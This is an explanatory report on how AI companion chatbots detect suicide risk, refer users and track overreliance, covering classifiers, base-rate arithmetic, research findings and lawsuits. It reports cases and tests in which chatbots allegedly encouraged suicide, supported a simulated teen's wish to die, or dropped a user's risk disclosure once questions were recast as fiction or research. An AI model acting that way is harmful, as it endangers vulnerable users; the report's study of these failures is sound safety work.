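# Technical Capabilities for Safe and Beneficial AI Companions: Detecting Risk, Referring Users and Tracking Wellbeing

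## How AI companions work, and the clinical terms their safeguards rely on

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person comes back to for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika, Character.AI and the Chinese service XiaoIce are products made for this purpose. Each offers characters with names and personalities and has millions of users. Other people form the same kind of attachment to general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

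Researchers disagree about which systems count as AI companions. Gill's *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection* limits the term to products that adapt to the user's mood, seek out and sustain contact, and present themselves as quasi-persons who care. That definition excludes ChatGPT, which was not designed to create attachment. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship to a human, whatever its designer intended. The wider definition is better for questions of safety, because people in distress confide in whatever chatbot they already use. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry, while her human therapist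 did not know that she was suicidal.

A national survey published in 2025 by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, according to UnHerd (2025). Just over half used one at least a few times a month, and 13% did so daily. According to Gill, boys more often wanted help with a problem (schoolwork, fitness, a gaming strategy, a quarrel), while girls more often wanted someone to talk to. Gill also says that around a third of men aged 18 to 30 have used a romantic AI companion. In a British survey, a quarter of vulnerable children said they would rather talk to AI than to a real person, compared with 12% of other children.

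Figures on use for mental health are newer but less precise. NPR cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten US adults used digital tools, a category much broader than chatbots, for their mental health. A 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* put comparable use among teenagers and young adults at up to one in five.

### The parts of a deployed system

Every AI companion is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, one fragment at a time. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing, then train it further to give the kinds of reply they want. Much of a companion's safe behaviour comes from this further training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, shift into supportive language and point people towards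 help. This training applies wherever the model is used and can cope with wording that nobody anticipated, but it does not guarantee a safe reply. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly offer a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then many messages later give an answer that the training should have prevented.

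The model itself retains no information between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the product's software assembles a text for the model to process. This text begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that runs the product, which users normally do not see. A system prompt can include local helpline numbers, forbidden topics or stricter rules for minors, and a company can rewrite it far faster than it can retrain a model. But the model processes these instructions along with the rest of the text, so it may not always follow them.

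Character instructions give the companion its name, history and manner. On many apps, users write them for themselves or for other users. The instructions can include limits, such as requiring the character to say that it is software when asked. They can also work against the safeguards. If they describe a devoted lover or a therapist, the companion is more likely to reply in character when it ought to drop the role.

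A memory store is a database outside the model. Software saves facts or passages from earlier conversations there and copies the relevant ones into the text the model reads before its next reply, which is how a companion can ask about yesterday's exam. The same mechanism can bring a warning into later conversations, as with the short, temporary safety summaries described in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

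Classifiers, or guard models, are separate models that read the user's messages, the chatbot's replies or both, and return a label or a score. When the score passes a threshold set by the company, the software may block the reply, show a banner, pass the conversation to a more cautious model or open a case for a human. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compared the main developers' public policies as of February 2026 and found that they used classifiers quite differently. Anthropic's classifier triggered a crisis banner in Claude. Google's Gemini answered flagged prompts with crisis resources and did not continue the conversation. Meta supplied a classifier, Llama Guard, and left outside developers to decide what to do with its labels. Role-play should influence a classifier less than it influences the chatbot, because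 the classifier does not play the character. But classifiers can still misjudge. OpenAI wrote that when ChatGPT let through content it should have blocked, the usual reason was that the classifier had underestimated the content's severity.

The interface is the part of the app that the user sees and uses. It includes break reminders, helpline buttons, age checks and parental controls, which work even when the model's reply is poor. However, the interface alone can't identify which users need help, so the more targeted of these measures take effect only after a classifier flags a possible risk.

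Human reviewers come last and see the smallest share of conversations. They can take irony, quotation and circumstances into account, and they can authorise contact with someone outside the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such process for adults, in which automated systems flag a conversation and trained staff review it before the company alerts a person the user chose in advance. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the volume of disturbing content in millions of messages.

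A safeguard that depends on several of these parts fails if any one of them fails. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reported that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, but no alert arrived. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Outside testers cannot easily settle the dispute, because a missing alert looks the same whether the classifier missed the message, a reviewer held the alert back or the link between the accounts had not taken effect.

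### Suicidality, self-injury and protection

Clinicians treat suicidality as a range of states rather than a yes-or-no condition. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. In its passive form, a person wishes to be dead but has no thought of acting. The range then runs through active thoughts of suicide, planning, intent and preparatory behaviour to an attempt. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people move along this range in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation. A label that was right at the start of a chat may therefore be wrong by the end.

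The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) gives professionals a common vocabulary for these steps. It uses questions to grade ideation in five levels: a wish to be dead; active but non-specific thoughts of suicide; thoughts that include a method, without intent to act; some intent, without a specific plan; and a specific plan with intent. Separate questions cover behaviour, from preparation through interrupted and abandoned attempts to actual attempts. Developers can borrow the levels to label conversations, but a classifier has only what the user wrote, whereas a clinician who is unsure of the level can ask.

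Non-suicidal self-injury means deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. It calls for different help than suicidal thoughts do. Dialectical behaviour therapy, which combines cognitive-behavioural techniques with mindfulness, teaches people who self-injure other ways to cope with intense emotion, while acknowledging the purpose the injury serves for them. Clinicians may respond to suicidal thoughts with more intensive safety planning. Yet self-injury and suicidality often occur in the same person, and Saltz and Leibowicz list past self-injury and past suicide attempts among the most reliable indicators of future suicide risk. A companion therefore makes a mistake if it treats every mention of self-injury as a suicidal emergency, or if it dismisses self-injury as minor.

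Some warning signs appear in a person's language. Besides direct statements, clinicians listen for two themes from the interpersonal theory of suicide: perceived burdensomeness, the belief that one is a burden on others, and thwarted belongingness, the sense of being cut off from others. Other signs are in a person's circumstances, such as isolation, a recent legal problem, a history of trauma or access to lethal means. Past behaviour is the strongest predictor, but most AI systems have no access to it.

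Even clinicians who have a patient's full history are bad at predicting individual outcomes. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Some in the field doubt that anyone should assign risk levels at all. Someone labelled "low risk" may soon act on thoughts they never voiced, and a person whose crisis has passed may be put in institutional care against their wishes because of a "high risk" label. These doubts apply even more to a chatbot, which knows less about the person than a clinician does.

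A safety plan is a document that a clinician and a patient write together. It records the patient's warning signs, coping strategies, social supports and emergency contacts, and it covers means restriction (putting firearms and other lethal means out of easy reach). In a warm handoff, a helper connects the person directly to the next source of care. A message telling someone to call 988, the US crisis line, is neither a safety plan nor a warm handoff.

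Protective factors make a suicide attempt less likely, even in someone who has suicidal thoughts. They include coping skills, reasons for living, supportive relationships and access to health care. A person can have both risk and protective factors. For example, close family ties may still strongly protect someone with depression and a recent loss. Protective factors can also grow with help, so an AI companion can do more than detect risk. It can help a user put reasons for living into words or draft a message to a friend. But a companion that takes the place of friends may weaken the protection those relationships provide.

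### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Any detector of risk makes two kinds of error, missed cases and false alarms, and researchers describe them with three measures.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases a classifier flags. If 100 users express suicidal thoughts and the classifier flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases it does not flag. If 1,000 users talk about exams, films and break-ups without any sign of risk, and the classifier does not flag 950 of them, its specificity is 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real. If reviewers open 200 flagged conversations and find real risk in 50, the positive predictive value is 25%.

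Machine-learning engineers, and OpenAI in its publications, call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". A high score on one measure does not imply a high score on another. For example, when real cases are very rare, even a good classifier can raise more false alarms than true ones.

### Where risk becomes visible

How well a detector works also depends on how much information it analyzes. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish five units of analysis, ranging from a single message to facts from outside the product.

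| Unit | What it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single turn | The words of one message | An explicit statement of intent |
| Conversation | How earlier messages change the meaning of later ones | An ordinary-looking request that follows an expression of despair |
| Several sessions | Links between separate chats | A disclosure on Monday and a related request in a new chat on Friday |
| Account | Age, linked parents, frequency of use, past alarms | A count of alarms that rises from week to week |
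| Outside signals | Facts that the user never typed | An earlier attempt, or a relative's worry |

Every developer in their comparison had at least a filter that checks single turns. These filters are the easiest to build and the easiest to get around. A user can do so deliberately, by calling a question research, or accidentally, because the worrying part came twenty messages earlier. By May 2026, OpenAI was training ChatGPT to connect signals within a conversation and, in rare high-risk situations, across conversations. Some protections apply to the whole account. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has moved anyone it estimates to be under 18, or who gives an age from 13 to 17, into a version with stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

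Outside signals are the hardest to obtain, and they are not always enough. In Rottenberg's case, the evidence was in the chat log, and the people around her had almost none of it. Wider units also reduce privacy, because a company can compare this week with last month only if it has kept last month's records.

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI is the main source for how often these signs appear. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for three groups. The head counts below are its percentages multiplied by the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time.

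| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

According to definitions quoted by the Australian Psychological Society, psychosis involves changes in thinking, beliefs and perception, while mania brings grandiose ideas, more energy and less need for sleep. The attachment row is closest to what later sections call emotional overreliance, which means relying on an AI for emotional support in a way that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy.

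OpenAI called these estimates an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. Some users fall into more than one row, so the rows cannot be added together. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit indicators, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. The estimates count conversations that match OpenAI's own categories and are not clinical assessments of users.

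OpenAI does not appear to have published newer percentages. In August 2026 NPR was still applying the 0.15% figure to 900 million weekly users, the number in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which gave more than 1.35 million people a week. This estimate assumes that the percentage had not changed.

Another figure from the same publication has been mistaken for ChatGPT's failure rate in everyday use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. The figure comes from a test in which 91% of the model's replies met OpenAI's standards. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the test did not measure how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use.

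### The Garcia and Raine cases

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he killed himself shortly after encouragement from a Character.AI chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026). Her lawyers also argued that the company had few if any mechanisms to protect him or to notify an adult about how often he was chatting and what the chats contained, as *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) recounts. If they were right, very little outside the character itself could have interrupted the conversations, and nobody was alerted to a pattern of use that was visible in the account's activity.

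The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial had tested Garcia's account. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the weekly number rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20. They say no human intervened. If this is accurate, the classifier detected risk in individual messages, but the system had no step that added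 up the flags across the account and showed the result to a person.

More lawsuits have followed, and a California court has coordinated several mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed their own complaints against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

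## Detecting acute risk in conversation

"Risk detection" can mean any of three tasks. Recognition is noticing that a message expresses distress or suicidal thoughts. Severity assessment is judging how serious the person's current state is, for instance whether someone who wishes to be dead also has a suicide plan. Prediction is forecasting what the person will do.

A companion can recognise possible suicidal thinking from a single message, such as one saying that the user's family would be better off without them. To judge severity, it needs to ask about facts the message leaves out, such as whether the user has a plan and how often the thoughts come. Even by asking, it cannot reliably predict whether the user will attempt suicide this week, partly because the user may not know either. A high score on recognition, severity assessment or prediction is therefore no evidence of a high score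 on the others. For example, a classifier that catches 97% of messages expressing suicidal thoughts does not necessarily identify 97% of the people who will die by suicide.

### Why prediction is so much harder

Clinicians have long classified patients as high or low risk, and these categories have some value in predicting suicide. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 37 studies that followed psychiatric patients for an average of 63 months. Among patients classified as high-risk, 5.5% died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the rest. But about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the patients who died by suicide had not been classified as high-risk.

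Acute risk is hard to detect mainly because suicide is rare. In a study of more than 80,000 people over four years, those who reported suicidal thoughts almost every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as those who reported none, but their risk was still only 0.3%. Teismann and colleagues cite a calculation for a hypothetical questionnaire with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If everyone in the United States filled it in, only 1.3% of the people it flagged would die by suicide.

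A companion would need to forecast suicide over a short period, but shorter forecasts produce even more false alarms for each correct one. For example, an alarm that someone will die within a week is false if they die three months later. Teismann and colleagues modelled this effect for patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals, a group with a very high suicide rate. Assuming realistic accuracy, a one-year forecast produced about 77 false alarms for each correct one, a one-week forecast about 660, and a one-day forecast about 4,600.

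Detection is also difficult because roughly 50 to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell anyone. The thoughts fluctuate too, so any assessment soon becomes outdated. Between 11 and 17% of people surveyed about a suicide attempt said they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand, and in such cases the chat may contain no sign of risk.

Machine learning has not solved the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms had a specificity of 91 to 95% but a sensitivity of only 45 to 82%, which was no better than the older questionnaires. At the general population's suicide rate, about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. Some studies reported much better figures because their samples were about half cases and half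 controls, a far higher share of cases than in any real population.

Most of those algorithms worked from health records, and there is some reason to doubt that private conversations hold better clues. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* reports that suicidal ideation was only weakly associated with later suicide among psychiatric inpatients and recently discharged patients. An explicit statement of suicidal thoughts, the clearest sign a companion is likely to see, is strong evidence that someone is suffering now but weak evidence that they will die by suicide.

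NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, warns clinicians not to use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. Teismann and colleagues describe an alternative based on severity, in which the clinician asks how frequent, intense and controllable the suicidal thoughts are, whether the person has intent or a plan, and how close they are to acting. The clinician then acts on what is already present, much as a doctor acts on chest pain without first predicting a heart attack. AI companions can take the same approach. A system can defensibly label a conversation "high risk" to describe what the user has disclosed, but not to predict what the user will do.

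### From a message to an alarm

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) defines six categories of mental health crisis for a system to detect: suicidal thoughts, self-injury, acute anxiety or panic, thoughts of hurting other people, distress over drug use or withdrawal, and dangerous risk-taking. A seventh label, "no crisis", covers everything else. The categories describe acute states, not diagnoses, so a user with long-standing depression who is having an ordinary day belongs under "no crisis". Problems that develop slowly, such as emotional overreliance, need separate detectors.

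The choice of categories limits what the system can find. The six categories don't include psychosis or mania, so a user who believes that strangers are controlling their thoughts may not fit any of them. The scheme also allows only one label per message, although self-injury and suicidal thoughts often occur together. A crisis filter from the health technology company Verily allows several labels. According to *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), it caught 99% of crisis messages in Verily's own test data, but it got at least one category wrong in 9.8% of the messages it flagged.

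Next, the developers need labelled examples. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues selected 2,252 texts from more than 239,000 in 12 public datasets. Four experts and three language models labelled the same 206 texts. The model that agreed best with the experts, GPT-4o mini, then labelled the other 2,046. This saves much expert time, but any kind of message that the model misreads will be mislabelled in the test set, and nobody will count the error.

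Developers must also decide how much of the conversation the classifier reads. Reading one message at a time takes little compute, but a single message is often ambiguous. The labelling system in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which looks for messages that endorse delusional beliefs, reads each message with the three before it. That context can show what "they did it again" refers to, but only if the user explained it within those three messages.

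The classifier produces a score from this window, and the developers choose the threshold at which the software acts. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system used at Cerebral, a US company through which patients message their clinicians. The software first selected messages that contained at least one term from a list of crisis-related words and phrases. A simple statistical model then estimated the probability that each selected message was a crisis. If the estimate was above 1%, a crisis specialist read the message and decided what to do. The threshold could be this low because a false alarm took up only about a minute of a specialist's time, while missing a crisis could do far more harm. Before the system was introduced, patients waited more than nine hours on average for a response. With the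 system running, the typical wait before a specialist saw a crisis message was 8 to 13 minutes.

Anthropic uses a similar sequence for Claude, but it ends in a much milder action. A small model scans active conversations on Claude.ai and flags possible suicidal ideation, as well as fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. Either flag brings up the crisis banner.

Anthropic says the classifier is meant to detect moments when further resources could help, so it is reasonable for it to flag fiction. A novelist loses little by seeing a banner, while someone who has given their own thoughts to a character may need it. But flagging fiction would be an error if a flag meant that the user was in danger, and the same flag would be a poor reason to call the user's family. Developers have to decide how much certainty each action requires when designing referrals before anyone can say whether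 a classifier is accurate enough.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model in late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations. Those figures measure the quality of the chatbot's replies. The company did not report the sensitivity or specificity of its classifier, so outsiders cannot yet judge how accurately it detects risk.

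### How rarity produces false alarms

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share of users were at risk on a service with 1,000,000 users, 1,500 people would be at risk and 998,500 would not.

A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of the 1,500 and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of everyone else, which is 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, or about 12%, are correct.

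| Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 1,485 | 9,985 | 13% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |

Catching nearly all the real cases barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that share almost fivefold, because false alarms come from a group more than 600 times as large as the group of real cases. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its estimates that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

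The same arithmetic complicates estimates of how many users are at risk. The classifier in the first row would flag 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share, so counting flags would far overstate the number of people at risk. A small change in specificity would also greatly alter the share of users flagged.

A classifier's specificity can also vary widely between datasets. Verily's filter had a specificity of 99.2% on the company's own dataset and 85.9% on one from NVIDIA, while its sensitivity hardly changed. In the imaginary service above, about 16% of alarms would be real at the higher specificity, but only about 1% at the lower, with some 140,000 false alarms. A developer can't predict from a classifier's published accuracy how many false alarms it will raise without testing it on the service's own conversations.

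Frequent checking adds to the number of false alarms. If a classifier with 99.9% specificity checks every message separately, and its errors are independent, a user who sends 100 harmless messages has almost a 10% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The true chance is likely lower because real errors tend to cluster: a user who jokes about death once will probably do it again. Still, the users who send a companion the most messages are the most exposed to false alarms.

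One way to reduce false alarms is to use two filters in sequence. Cerebral's system used a word list to remove nine-tenths of messages, then applied a statistical model to the rest. In its October 2022 test, 0.55% of the 102,471 messages were crises, and the model had a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. If Cerebral had applied the model to every message at that specificity, about 15% of its alarms would have been real. With the word list in place, 66% were. But the list also missed some crises. When Swaminathan and colleagues examined the failures, they found messages with phrases such as "tired of being alive" that were not on the list.

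### Long conversations and real users

Most tests of detection use short prompts, but people talk to companions at length. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, measured how conversation length affects detection. They took 400 statements that clinicians had checked, some expressing suicidal ideation and some not, and inserted them at different depths in eight transcripts, five from real psychotherapy and three synthetic. 49 language models and eight clinicians judged whether each statement expressed suicidal ideation. The team registered its plan in advance, which guards against choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result.

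The measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if both sensitivity and positive predictive value are high. In every family of models, F1 fell as the conversation before the statement grew, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both with no preceding conversation and after 200 turns. Even after 200 turns, eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians on this task.

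The content of the conversation mattered more than its length. When Kalinich and colleagues extended the test to 1,500 turns for twelve leading models, accuracy dropped most after adversarial material, meaning earlier turns designed to push the model off course. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the lost accuracy after a therapy transcript, but only 38% after adversarial material. Repetition is therefore an easy partial fix for ordinary long chats. A separate classifier that reads a short window would also avoid much of the decline, but it would miss any context that earlier turns provide.

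The study is a limited guide to how models would perform as companions. Each inserted statement either expressed suicidal ideation or did not, so the models had to recognise a disclosure among other material, but did not have to infer suicidal ideation from hints scattered over an evening. The real transcripts also recorded people talking to therapists, who ask questions that a companion may not.

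Evidence from users of a deployed chatbot is much scarcer. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 randomly sampled conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Ash's conversational model is trained to handle risk, and an independent classifier for suicide and self-injury adds a second layer of protection.

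The researchers had a language model read each conversation four times and pick out possible cases. Clinicians reviewed the possible cases that the classifier had not flagged and confirmed 80 cases of suicidal ideation or self-injury. In 77 of these, the conversational model had still given the user crisis resources. The other three involved self-injury, and in one the only clue was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message.

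The second layer was clearly worth adding. The classifier alone performed less well than the headline result. Clinicians did not review the 456 conversations that both the classifier and the language model flagged. If all 456 were real cases, the classifier caught about 85% of the cases among the conversations the language model flagged, and it caught a smaller share if some were false alarms.

Clinicians also reviewed 600 random conversations, without seeing any labels, to check for cases the language model might have missed. They found six real cases. The language model had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, so 55% of its flags were correct. Ash had provided crisis resources in all six cases. From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that Ash fails to provide needed resources in at most 0.5% of conversations. However, that rate is a share of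 all conversations, and only 1% of them involved risk. Ash's response to the six real cases is encouraging, but six are too few to rule out that it misses a substantial share of real cases.

Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, say there is virtually no research on live detection of acute risk in the general-purpose chatbots and companion apps that most people use.

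### The middle of the range

Chatbots judge severity better when the case is extreme. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested each chatbot on 112 fictional psychiatric cases. For each case, the chatbot had to choose one of four options: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, or immediate assessment. Several authors have ties to Microsoft, which sells AI assistants and paid for the study's clinician ratings.

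The chatbots recognised 94.4% of emergencies. For cases that needed assessment within a week, they chose the right answer 19.6% of the time, less than the 25% expected from picking one of the four answers at random. They overestimated the urgency in 763 of their 786 mistakes.

The chatbots generally ranked the cases correctly by severity but set the boundaries between levels too low. A simple correction to each chatbot's labels improved accuracy without causing the chatbots to miss more emergencies. The researchers tested the correction on reworded messages about the same cases, so it is unclear whether it would work on new ones. The improvement suggests that much of the error comes from the thresholds, which developers can adjust.

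Some of the chatbots' errors may also have occurred because the cases had no clear right answer. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed 63% of the time, and they agreed less about the intermediate levels than about the extremes. But even among cases where at least three-quarters of the clinicians agreed, the chatbots did worst on those that needed assessment within a week.

Earlier research also found that chatbots were weak at judging intermediate risk, but the pattern of errors was different. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul et al., 2026) reviewed 11 studies published between 2021 and 2025. One found that an early version of ChatGPT consistently underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt. In another, three chatbots rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high. Developers have since trained their models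 to be more cautious about self-harm, which may explain why the models now mostly overestimate urgency. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest this explanation but have not tested it.

The chatbots still underrated 23 emergencies, and they reported high confidence in all 23. They also reported high confidence in almost every other answer, so a developer could not use the stated confidence to decide which cases a human should check. The test was easier than real use because each message contained every relevant fact, at a median length of 564 words. Few people in distress write messages that long and complete, so a companion normally has to ask for the missing facts.

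### Hard cases

**Indirect cues.** Keyword filters miss messages that avoid the keywords, and users sometimes avoid them on purpose. One Ash user invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When later messages contained only the code, the classifier did not flag them. The conversational model could interpret them because the user had explained the code to it, and it offered crisis resources. Giving a classifier more of the conversation would help in such cases, but adding phrases to a keyword list would not. If the user explains the code in one session and uses it in another, the system also needs memory across sessions to detect the risk.

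A user might mention losing a job and then ask a factual question about a place, where the answer could also help someone plan a suicide. Each part is ordinary on its own, so a classifier that reads only the question has no sign of risk to detect. Zuromski and colleagues describe a study in which chatbots responded inappropriately to prompts of this kind at least 20% of the time. The two parts together are a reason for concern, but many people lose jobs and ask about buildings, so a classifier can't tell from the text alone whether the user is suicidal. The companion learns more by asking how the user is doing than by scoring the message again.

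"This essay will be the death of me" is easy to recognise as a figure of speech, but dark humour is much harder to judge when a user jokes every night about not being around next year, because people also use jokes to find out how a listener will react to the truth. Labelling rules tend not to resolve this difficulty. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, for example, excludes jokes, fiction and figures of speech from its definition of a delusional message, which leaves each annotator to decide what is a joke. Its three human raters agreed only moderately on users' messages, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the messages its language model flagged, a third were not delusional by the raters' majority judgement. Disagreement between raters limits how confident we can be in a classifier trained on their labels.

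**Fiction.** A user who writes about suicide in a story may only be writing fiction, or may be using it to hide real risk. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test in which users first stated clearly that they were at high risk, then recast their questions as hypothetical or academic. Many models then disregarded the first statement. A classifier should therefore still take an earlier disclosure into account when the user moves into fiction. Without such a disclosure, the fictional framing is weak evidence either way, and a response as light as Anthropic's banner is appropriate.

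Adolescents often disclose risk indirectly, casually and a little at a time. In one test, a fictional teenage girl said she wanted to join her AI friends in eternity, and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. Chatbots have become much better at recognising explicit statements from simulated teenagers, but they still have trouble recognising warning signs spread over several messages. Adults wrote these simulations, and according to Zuromski and colleagues, none of the evaluations had used real conversations between young people and chatbots. The closest evidence from real conversations comes from Cerebral, where the system was as sensitive for patients aged 18 to 21 as for everyone else. That result is based on about 40 crises among young adults writing to their own clinicians.

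**Other languages.** Almost all of this evidence is in English, and Elbarbary and colleagues found no cross-cultural evaluation in any of the studies they reviewed. Detection can work in other languages, and *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites strong results for Portuguese from a model called BERTimbau. But idioms for despair do not translate word for word, and people in some cultures may describe distress mainly as pain or tiredness. Verily's filter lost 13 percentage points of specificity when it was moved to a different dataset. A developer who launches in a new language with the old thresholds should expect performance to shift too, by an amount they can't know beforehand.

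**Psychosis and mania.** People in these states often do not think that they are ill. They may open a chat to discuss a business plan they believe will change the world, or neighbours they believe are spying on them, and never mention their mental health. The warning sign is the content of the belief. A manic user may sound delighted, so a classifier that looks for sadness can miss the mania.

The little test data available suggests that crisis classifiers can miss severe psychological decompensation (a breakdown in a person's ability to function). *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a test of one classifier on 40 Reddit posts, ten for each of three kinds of crisis and ten with no crisis. The classifier caught every post about imminent harm to self or others and labelled all ten harmless posts correctly. But its "no crisis" label was right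 only 77% of the time, so it must have labelled about three of the ten decompensation posts as harmless. These errors are missed crises, not the slight tendency towards false alarms described in the paper. Ten posts are too few to estimate the miss rate reliably.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the chatbots' reasons for underrating emergencies. The chatbots had often recognized that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe, but chose a less urgent level because the person had expressed no active suicidal intent and was not violent.

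Better detection of risk would solve only part of the problem. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares how six language models handled 4,200 matched conversations, in which the simulated user was either distressed and delusional or only distressed. The models detected the distress equally well in both cases but differed in whether they acted on it.

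## Detecting emotional overreliance and harmful companion behaviour

Crisis detectors are designed to identify immediate danger, but emotional overreliance usually builds up over weeks, in messages that look harmless individually. For example, "I had an awful day and wanted to tell you first" is an ordinary thing to say to a friend. Whether it is a warning sign depends on how often the user says it, who else they tell and how the companion replies.

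### From frequent use to harm

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and help managing their feelings. It distinguishes this from overreliance and from relational harm, an adverse outcome that arises within or through the relationship. Using a companion a lot or being fond of it does not count as any of these. Each of the first four examples in the table fits its own row but not the next.

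| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Spending a lot of time with the companion | A student plays a fantasy adventure with a chatbot for two hours a night and would happily switch to another app |
| Attachment | An emotional bond with this particular companion | A woman says good morning to her companion every day and would miss it, but she phones her sister when she is upset |
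| Reliance | Turning to the companion for comfort | A nurse talks to his companion after bad shifts, but also talks to friends and can go a week without the app |
| Overreliance | Compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing reliance | A man keeps trying to stop opening the app for comfort at night and keeps going back, but his sleep, work and friendships have not suffered |
| Relational harm | An adverse outcome of the relationship | A woman stops seeing her friends after her companion repeatedly tells her that they do not understand her |

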